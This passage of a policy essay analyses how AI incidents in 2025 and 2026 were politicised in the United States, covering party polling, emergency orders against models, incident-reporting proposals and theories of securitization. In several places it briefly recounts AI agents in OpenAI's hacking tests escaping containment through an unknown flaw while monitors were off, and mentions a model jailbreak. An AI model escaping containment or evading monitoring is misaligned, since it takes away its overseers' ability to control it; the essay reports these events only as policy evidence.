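| Navigator, December 2025 | 23% | 25% | A majority chose neither or did not know |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 13% |

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* and Siena found a small Republican lead that same September. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. Part of the explanation is that Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so voters without a firm opinion probably named the party they already preferred. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), the Democrats led by 13 points on AI and by 12 in the race for the House, so there was little sign that AI itself had won them support.

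### What experiments add

An experiment assigns news reports at random, so other events are unlikely to explain differences in how people respond. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television reports of either computer attacks or conventional terrorism against important infrastructure. Computer attacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people, and anger explained this support better than fear did.

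*Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* examines support for regulation instead. Snider, Shandler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,022 Israelis to see simulated news of a deadly cyberattack, news of a nonlethal one, or neither. People who saw an attack felt more threatened and therefore supported stricter cybersecurity rules. Those who saw the deadly attack tended to want the government to warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw the nonlethal attack tended to support government oversight.

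Nobody died in the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. If these results carry over, such incidents should increase demand for oversight more than for retaliation. The Quinnipiac poll is at least consistent with that, since 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

The same research team goes further in Political Violence at a Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, writing that even minor attacks can lead people to give up civil liberties and that its findings recur "across partisan lines". The team's *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2023) argues that governments should judge an attack partly by the distress it causes. That article is an internal meta-analysis, which combines the results of the team's own earlier studies. Combining them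 makes the estimates more precise but can't correct a weakness all the studies share.

One likely weakness of these experiments is that participants answer questions right after seeing a dramatic report. Outside the laboratory, the news competes with other stories, and people have weeks to forget it. Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues note another limitation in *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, which is that most studies of public support for surveillance cover a single country. For the question of parties, the most important omission is that participants don't hear from politicians, while real voters hear about an attack together with their leaders' opinions of it.

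Politicians' opinions can change voters' minds. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one on the same issue. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his. A good experiment on AI would describe the Hugging Face breach to some people as the work of a runaway AI and to others as the result of a company's negligence, and vary whether a Democrat or a Republican was raising the alarm.

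### Trump moves, but only part of the way

Trump gave Republican voters mixed signals about AI in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also rejected a slowdown because it might let China get ahead. Three weeks later he put the country's intelligence chief in charge of a new AI task force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while accepting that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

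By November he had stopped dismissing the danger, but he still objected to anything that might help China. The "hoax" remark also seems to conflict with his administration's order against Fable 5 three months earlier. The two are compatible if he feared foreign spies with an American model but did not believe that AI could threaten humanity by itself. That position would support emergency action against particular users or companies, but not lasting rules for the whole industry.

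Republicans had not simply adopted Trump's view. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online in the two days after the "hoax" remark. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and another 42 per cent were not sure. Democrats were much more certain, with 86 per cent disapproving of his AI policy. In both parties, most voters would put safety before innovation in AI, including 73 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats.

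### Republicans against Republicans

The Republican split became obvious in 2025, before Anthropic's espionage report. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas promoted a version of it in the Senate. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their power to regulate AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman who had voted for the bill, said she had not known the ban was in it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

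That was the most united vote either party has cast on AI regulation, and the security argument was on the losing side. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, was concerned about children and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. In December 2025, Trump tried again to block state AI laws, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, answered that an executive order could not override state legislatures.

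Trump's industry allies, among them David Sacks, want few rules and fast growth. Populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, distrust large technology companies and worry about jobs and families. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 to propose that developers submit advanced models to government testing before release. The AI Kill Switch Act also has a sponsor from each party. Such bills show that the parties can cooperate, but a single Republican sponsor is weak evidence of wider Republican support in Congress.

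Chip exports are a harder test of party unity because members of Congress had to vote on them. The dispute was mostly between Congress and a White House that wanted to allow more sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee almost unanimously approved a Republican bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, although Sacks opposed it. The Senate had earlier backed a proposal by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren to make chip makers serve American customers first. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final defence act. Some legislators still used the issue for party purposes. Democrats, for example, used the December 2025 espionage hearing to attack Trump's chip policy.

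Democrats disagree with each other too. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who caucuses with them, called for a national halt to new data centres. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one the next year. Democrats have mostly treated AI as a matter for safety laws, consumer protection and limits on corporate power, which can be justified by AI's risks without citing a foreign enemy.

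### Money on both sides of both parties

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, and both sides of the debate over AI regulation backed candidates from both parties. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It set up one affiliate to support Democrats and another to support Republicans. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports AI safeguards. That group is led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican congressman, and it also backs candidates from both parties.

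This money deepens the divisions within the parties more than the division between them. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and whom it opposed in a Democratic primary. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, which suggests the industry had reasons to keep his wing of the Republican party friendly.

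Election results are a poor measure of what voters think about AI. One advertisement against Bores attacked him over the immigration work of his former employer, the data company Palantir, rather than his AI law. Quinnipiac found that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, but in Navigator's October poll far more people named the cost of living as a priority than named AI.

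### A shared enemy or a party badge?

One hypothesis is that a shared outside threat brings the parties together. If so, the gap between their voters should shrink after an incident, and legislators should vote together for a response. A rival hypothesis is that views on a threat become a sign of party loyalty once leaders take sides. Voters would then learn which view belongs to their party, and the gap should grow.

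American surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 suggests that the security argument can unite the parties at one time and divide them at another. Six weeks after the attacks, the Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance. In January 2006, with a Republican president, the Pew Research Center found that 75 per cent of Republicans and 37 per cent of Democrats considered the NSA's monitoring programme acceptable. In June 2013, with a Democratic president, 52 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats considered an NSA programme acceptable. Pew asked about different programmes, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the parties' reversal is hard to explain without the change of president.

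Something similar has begun with AI. Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* reports that 50 and 51 per cent of the two parties were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The obvious explanation is that a Republican was running the government. In Annenberg's first survey, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought that Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues Annenberg tested.

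The badge hypothesis therefore explains fairly well whom voters trust, but explains less well what they want. When Trump turned against regulation, Republican voters' support for it hardly changed in the Navigator polls. The shared-threat hypothesis explains the votes on chip exports, where the restrictions burden a foreign rival and a few suppliers. It fails for measures that would slow American companies, because the same rival then becomes a reason not to act. In 2012, senators similarly agreed about the danger of cyberattacks but divided over the cost to business.

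The evidence can't show how much incidents such as the Hugging Face breach contributed, because Navigator's polls were ten months apart and Annenberg's second survey ended too early. Both also asked about regulation, which is part of ordinary politics. A more direct test of securitization would be to ask voters whether the government should be able to withdraw a model by secret letter, and then see whether their answers changed when the other party held the White House.

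## Does emergency treatment produce good rules, and when is it justified?

Voters might accept a secret letter that withdraws an AI model even if the resulting rule is bad. Emergency powers let officials stop a problem quickly, but do little to explain its cause or prevent it from happening again. Incident reporting, outside audits and liability are slower, but mostly better at both. A government can still be right to act first and investigate later when waiting could cause serious harm, provided it has a way to find and undo its mistakes.

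### Stopping a model or learning from a failure

People who see an AI incident as a security threat tend to ask for shutdown powers, limits on who can use a model, and secrecy. Those who see it as an accident, as Klonick saw the Hugging Face breach, tend to ask for reporting, inspection and compensation. We can estimate what each remedy would have done from OpenAI's timeline of the breach.

| Remedy | Likely effect on the breach | Main weakness |
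|---|---|---|
| Shutdown power | Little, since OpenAI could already stop its tests | Somebody has to notice the danger first |
| Access limits | None, since the models ran inside OpenAI | They shut out defenders too |
| Secrecy | None beforehand, and less learning afterwards | Outsiders cannot correct mistakes |
| Incident reporting | An outside warning about six weeks earlier | Staff must recognise an incident and admit it |
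| Audit of test containment | A good chance of finding that the monitors were off | The auditor needs access and skill |
| Liability | A financial reason to take precautions | It is slow and needs a known victim |

OpenAI could have stopped its agents after the alert of 27 June, but its staff saw no need to. A government official with a kill switch would have been no more likely to stop them without knowing about the alert, so the usefulness of a shutdown power depends on how well companies report such alerts to the government.

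Access limits suited the Mythos case better, because keeping a hacking tool from criminals for a few months gives software makers time to fix flaws.

Secrecy can also protect people while a flaw is being repaired, but it becomes dangerous when an agency keeps the flaw secret for its own use. *Desecuritising cybersecurity* (Burton and Lain, 2020) gives the example of WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in 150 countries in May 2017 and demanded payment. It used a Windows flaw that the NSA had known about and had not disclosed. It caused roughly $4 billion in damage, and British hospitals were among the victims. An independent analyst, not a security agency, found how to switch it off. Burton and Lain argue that Microsoft could have released a repair if the NSA had told it about the flaw, but Microsoft had released one for its newer systems two months before the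 attack, and many organisations had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time, but it would not have protected everyone.

An auditor who visited OpenAI before its hacking tests might have missed the unknown flaw the agents used to escape, but would probably have found, with a simple checklist, that the company was not running its monitors on those tests. The auditor would need a legal right to look, because a company that invites its own inspectors can limit what they inspect. For example, the terms of METR's investigation excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

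Under liability, companies choose their own precautions and pay if they choose badly. This works best when the harm is large enough to justify a lawsuit but small enough for the company to afford. Hugging Face's losses may be trivial to OpenAI, while a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Congress faced the problem of unaffordable damages with nuclear power in 1957, and responded by requiring insurance and capping what the industry would owe.

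### A report within 24 hours

One proposal keeps the national security purpose but replaces improvised orders with a fixed procedure. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggested it before any of the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Alejandro Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The procedure would have five steps:

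1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case". This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a non-expert attack a power grid.
2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if nobody has come to harm.
3. The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
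4. If the danger is still spreading, the agency coordinates the effort to contain it.
5. The agency can then investigate, with access to the model and the company's records, and order every developer with the same weakness to fix it.

Ortega borrowed these steps from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Nuclear plants have to report failures that could have mattered as well as those that did. In 2024, a plant in Connecticut reported that a backup barrier against radiation leaks had not worked for eight hours, though nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Investigations in these industries have also led to lasting rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant.

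The definition of an incident is the most useful part of the plan. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, so engineers have to guess what is plausible. Comparing an event with a written claim is easier. California's 2025 frontier AI law also requires reports, normally within 15 days, but as passed it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so the loss of control in the Hugging Face breach would not have counted.

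Ortega's plan would also have missed the breach, because it covers only publicly available models and the breach happened during OpenAI's own tests. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally. If OpenAI had been required to claim that models under test could not reach the internet, the agency would have heard about a violation some six weeks before the break-in, because an OpenAI team found forbidden internet access in late May. Officials might have dismissed the report, as OpenAI's staff dismissed the June alert, but they would have had less reason than the staff to keep an expensive test running.

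Developers would also have an incentive to claim as little as possible, because fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. To counter this, Ortega would let the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would bring the plan closer to licensing. The plan also does not specify how to treat open-weight models or how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

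Ortega would let one agency both investigate incidents and order the fixes. American aviation divides these jobs between the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the rules. That division seems worth copying, because an investigator who does not write the rules can more easily say they were bad. The investigating agency should also publish what it can. If it classified every report, outside researchers could not tell whether the fixes addressed the real cause.

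### Security as an argument against rules

Politicians and companies also use national security to argue for fewer rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The next month, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

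Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three claims. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A review of environmental rules, which Abiri uses as a comparison, found that they generally had little effect on competitiveness. And a country that drops its safeguards makes it easier for its enemies to get hacking tools and knowledge of biological weapons.

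The first argument is less convincing for hacking than for AI in general, because the American lead in hacking is still several months, and defenders can use that time to repair software. How fast abilities spread also limits what regulation can do, since American rules cannot contain a dangerous ability once foreign developers have it.

The race with China is a serious objection to some rules and a poor one to others, though politicians often use it against regulation as a whole. Rules differ in how much they slow companies. Amodei's proposed waiting period could use up much of the American lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. A duty to report an incident within a day would take some staff time, and would make accidents at American companies less likely whatever China did.

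Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a similar complaint about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that talk of an arms race has loosened the standards for judging whether a system is safe enough to use. In their view, this would weaken American defences, because unreliable models make mistakes and have weaknesses that enemies can exploit.

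Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with the Cold War, when American engineers developed careful ways of measuring risk during a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought close to the everyday risks that people accept. He also thought that in a democracy experts should calculate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both calculate the risk and decide how much is acceptable. They add that the companies use engineering terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" more loosely than engineers do, so that their claims sound better tested than they are.

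The comparison makes the Cold War look somewhat better than it was. In those years, the American government exposed soldiers and nearby residents to fallout from weapons tests and told them little about the danger. But the point about who sets the limit is sound, and it applies equally to the NSA's classified threshold for dangerous models and to Ortega's plan, which is built on safety cases. If a developer chooses both the claims in its safety case and the standard they must meet, the duty to report incidents will not achieve much.

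In 2026 the American government used security arguments against Anthropic, first to loosen the limits on military use of Claude and then to take two models off the market. In both cases, treating AI as a security matter let a few officials decide with little public debate, though it does not by itself make the rules stricter or looser.

### Protecting a country or protecting humanity

Some dangers threaten every country, so governments would do best to restrain themselves together. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why they so often fail to. In his dissertation abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he blames rivalry between the great powers. He argues that because no world government can act for humanity, macrosecuritization (treating a danger as a security threat to all of humanity) succeeds only if the most powerful states agree on the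 danger. It fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

Sears studied atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much domestic influence national security advocates had, and what leaders believed about the threat.

The atomic bomb is the clearest failure. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not stop building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. The post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which builds on Sears's work, says that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around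 the bomb and found it hard to give up. The journal article that the post summarises, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), warns that reliance on nuclear weapons will eventually end in catastrophe. The post suggests that AI might follow the same path, because each further step could look profitable and fairly safe even if the whole series was very dangerous.

Critics have used Sears's argument against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner urged the United States to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security and reach it before China. The essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The critics argue that such language helps create the race it describes, because a government that thinks its survival depends on winning will not want to pause or share control.

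Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly on safety grounds, because a country one or two years ahead could spend six months making superintelligence safe, while a country only a month or two ahead could not. The critics doubt that security officials would use a lead that way. They point out that the United States kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's bomb project failed. Trump's behaviour in September 2026 also supports their view, because he rejected a slowdown for fear of China even though American companies were ahead. Anthropic did give up six weeks of its lead in November, but the decision was made by a company rather than a government.

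Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reply that a government can protect everyone while trying to protect only itself. If it makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, it also keeps the models from terrorists. Requiring laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA makes people abroad safer too. Countries gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty banning them. The treaty also shows the limits of an agreement between rivals, because the Soviet Union signed it and secretly went on making the weapons.

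Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that national measures can do harm. Governments that mainly want to beat a rival will probably put AI to military use and take less care. In an extreme case, one might attack another's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead. The researchers think the most important factor is whether officials worry more about a danger that countries share or about rival countries.

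The June 2026 order had effects of both kinds. The ban on foreign users took a defensive tool away from America's allies. The filter that Anthropic built to get the order lifted protected people everywhere from the reported jailbreak. The useful part dealt with the model's behaviour and would have worked just as well without mentioning nationality.

### Less security, more politics

The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization, which means returning an issue to normal politics. E-International Relations quotes its view that security is "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics". Wæver, whose slogan was "less security, more politics!", argued that security and insecurity both involve a threat, although people usually treat them as opposites and so try to maximise security. A family with guards at the gate may be secure, but it is still living with a threat that other families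 don't have to think about. On this view, a government should try to turn a threat into an ordinary problem, not just add defences against it.

He also distrusted the people who declare emergencies. He wrote that trying to force change on a ruling elite is like playing against someone who can change the rules at any time. He thought exposing the elite's selfish motives did little good, because no neutral definition of the people's "real" security could replace the elite's.

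Burton and Lain describe what desecuritization would mean for computer attacks. They think it is too late to avoid the language of emergency altogether, but that governments and journalists should at least drop comparisons with Pearl Harbor. They say governments should also avoid defensive measures that rivals will mistake for preparations to attack, report the software flaws they find to the makers, and plan for recovery, since some attacks will always succeed. Burton and Lain want to move work from armies and intelligence agencies to the police, civilian agencies and the services that attacks disrupt, such as hospitals. But they recognise that agencies and companies that benefit from alarm have little reason to end it.

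Much of this applies well to AI. Project Glasswing was mostly ordinary repair work, however people described it, and hospitals will need backup plans whether a person or a model attacks them. But if a model can break into a bank, the bank is just as exposed when officials call the threat routine. Wæver's preference is a sensible default, but it includes no test for when a government should abandon it.

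### When may a government break its own rules?

In *Symposium introduction*, the political theorist Rita Floyd summarises her theory of when emergency treatment is justified. The theory, called just securitization, is modelled on the old tradition of asking when a war is just. Floyd accepts that emergency measures are sometimes right, for instance against a highly lethal infectious disease, and sets five conditions for starting them. The table applies these conditions to the June order, using public information.

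| Floyd's condition | The June order |
|---|---|
| A real threat to survival or essential character | Not shown, since weaker models could do what alarmed officials |
| Something that deserves protection | Met, since people depend on the networks at risk |
| A sincere intention to protect it | Probably met, despite the government's quarrel with Anthropic |
| More expected good than harm | Doubtful, since all users lost both models for little visible gain |
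| A better chance of success than milder measures | Probably not met, since a new filter solved the reported problem |

The order fails on the public evidence, mainly because it does not meet the first and last conditions. Secret evidence about foreign military intelligence could change the finding on the first condition, but it would have less effect on the last unless it also showed why officials could not wait for a filter.

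Floyd also requires officials carrying out an emergency measure to address only the threat that justified it, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. The order met these requirements poorly too, because it covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

It did better on Floyd's rules for ending an emergency, which call for ending it publicly and promptly and taking steps to keep it from returning. Lutnick publicly lifted the controls after eighteen days, but he kept the power to reimpose them, and foreign customers mostly had no right to compensation. Floyd would also say eighteen days was too long if the order was unjust from the start, since an unjust emergency should end immediately.

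An emergency measure that meets all five conditions is permissible but not required. Floyd thinks it becomes a duty once ordinary political measures have failed to remove the threat. In June, officials had tried ordinary persuasion for less than a day.

Floyd's standard is very strict, and she concedes that no real case may ever have met it. In a thesis on the theory, Rataj objects that it depends on identifying "real" threats, although officials are usually unsure what an enemy can do or intends to do. The criminologist Ian Loader, replying in Floyd's symposium, doubts that people will apply such a test during an emergency. Officials often deny that they are doing anything exceptional, so they will say the test does not apply to them.

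A government can also act fast without claiming that anyone's survival is at stake. In March 2019 American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 Max after two crashes killed 346 people. They used their ordinary power over unsafe aircraft, and the grounding lasted 20 months. Congress could create a similar power over AI models, with published grounds for using it and a right of appeal. Officials would then have less need to stretch export law, and Floyd's conditions could apply only to measures that break the rules.

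### How much should one alarm count?

The officials who acted in June could not know whether the threat was real. They had to judge how far to trust a warning, which depends on how often its source raises false alarms.

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials look at 1,000 possible threats, of which 100 are real. A nervous source raises the alarm for 90 per cent of the real threats and 60 per cent of the others, which gives 90 true alarms and 540 false ones. A threat it flags therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of being real, up from 10 per cent before the alarm. A careful source also flags 90 per cent of the real threats but only 10 per cent of the others, which gives 90 true alarms and 90 false ones. A threat it flags has a 50 per cent chance of being real.

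| Source | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Careful | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The two sources are equally good at catching real threats, so a source can't be judged by its past successes alone. One that has never missed a threat may still be nearly useless. A company that gains publicity from warnings, or an agency that will take the blame for a missed attack, has a reason to become a nervous source even if everyone there is honest.

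A 14 per cent chance that a threat is real can still justify action. Acting is worthwhile if the chance, multiplied by the harm that action would prevent, is greater than the cost of acting. At 14 per cent, or one in seven, the harm prevented has to be more than seven times the cost. A $100 million shutdown is therefore worth ordering if it would prevent an attack that would do more than $700 million of damage, and the NotPetya cyberattack did more than $10 billion.

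This reasoning is sound but easy to abuse. With $10 billion at stake and a $100 million shutdown, any chance of disaster above 1 per cent would justify action. Officials would then have had reason to act before the alarm, when the chance was 10 per cent, and could go on acting almost indefinitely. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify nearly any measure this way, which is one danger of hypersecuritization.

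The calculation also assumes that the measure works. Suppose attackers could use other models instead, so the shutdown would prevent only 5 per cent of the expected damage. One-seventh of $10 billion is about $1.4 billion, and 5 per cent of that is about $71 million, less than the shutdown costs. Other models could write the exploit that worried officials in June, so if that example was typical of what the jailbreak could do, the order probably prevented very little damage.

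Asking for a second opinion can be more useful than arguing at length about the first. Suppose officials act on the nervous source's alarm and then ask the careful source, which judges independently. The chance that the threat is real rises from 14 to 60 per cent if the careful source also raises the alarm, and falls below 2 per cent if it does not. Two warnings based on the same company's report are not independent and should count as one. A government that cannot wait for the second opinion can impose a short restriction and request the opinion at once.

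### Expiry dates and review

American surveillance law already has a procedure of this kind. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. The court normally hears only the government's side and rarely refuses, but officials know from the start that they will have to show a judge their evidence.

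A similar rule for AI models could let officials restrict a model immediately for, say, 14 days. They would have to give the company written reasons on the first day and show their evidence to an independent, security-cleared reviewer before the order lapsed. The company could submit its own evidence. Under such a rule, a reviewer in June 2026 would have seen Anthropic's tests of other models and could have asked what the order was achieving. Instead, Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order.

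Expiry dates do little if renewal is automatic. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The Patriot Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. But an expiry date can force a decision, as in 2020, when three surveillance powers lapsed because Congress and the president could not agree to renew them. This is more likely if someone other than the official who imposed the measure has to approve its renewal, and if renewal requires newer evidence than the original warning.

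Several of the 2026 measures have no such date, including Trump's June order on early access and Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department. Secrecy about the weaknesses in cryptography also needs a deadline.

A restriction with an expiry date could lapse while the danger is still growing. That is less likely if a reviewer can extend it on good evidence. Officials might also hesitate to act if they know a reviewer could embarrass them two weeks later. Some hesitation is useful. To avoid too much, the reviewer should judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available that day, and decide separately whether the restriction should continue.

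Reviewers could also keep a public count of how many alarms from each company and agency turned out to be right, leaving out details that would help attackers. After a few years, officials could begin to estimate each source's rate of false alarms, which they can only guess at now.
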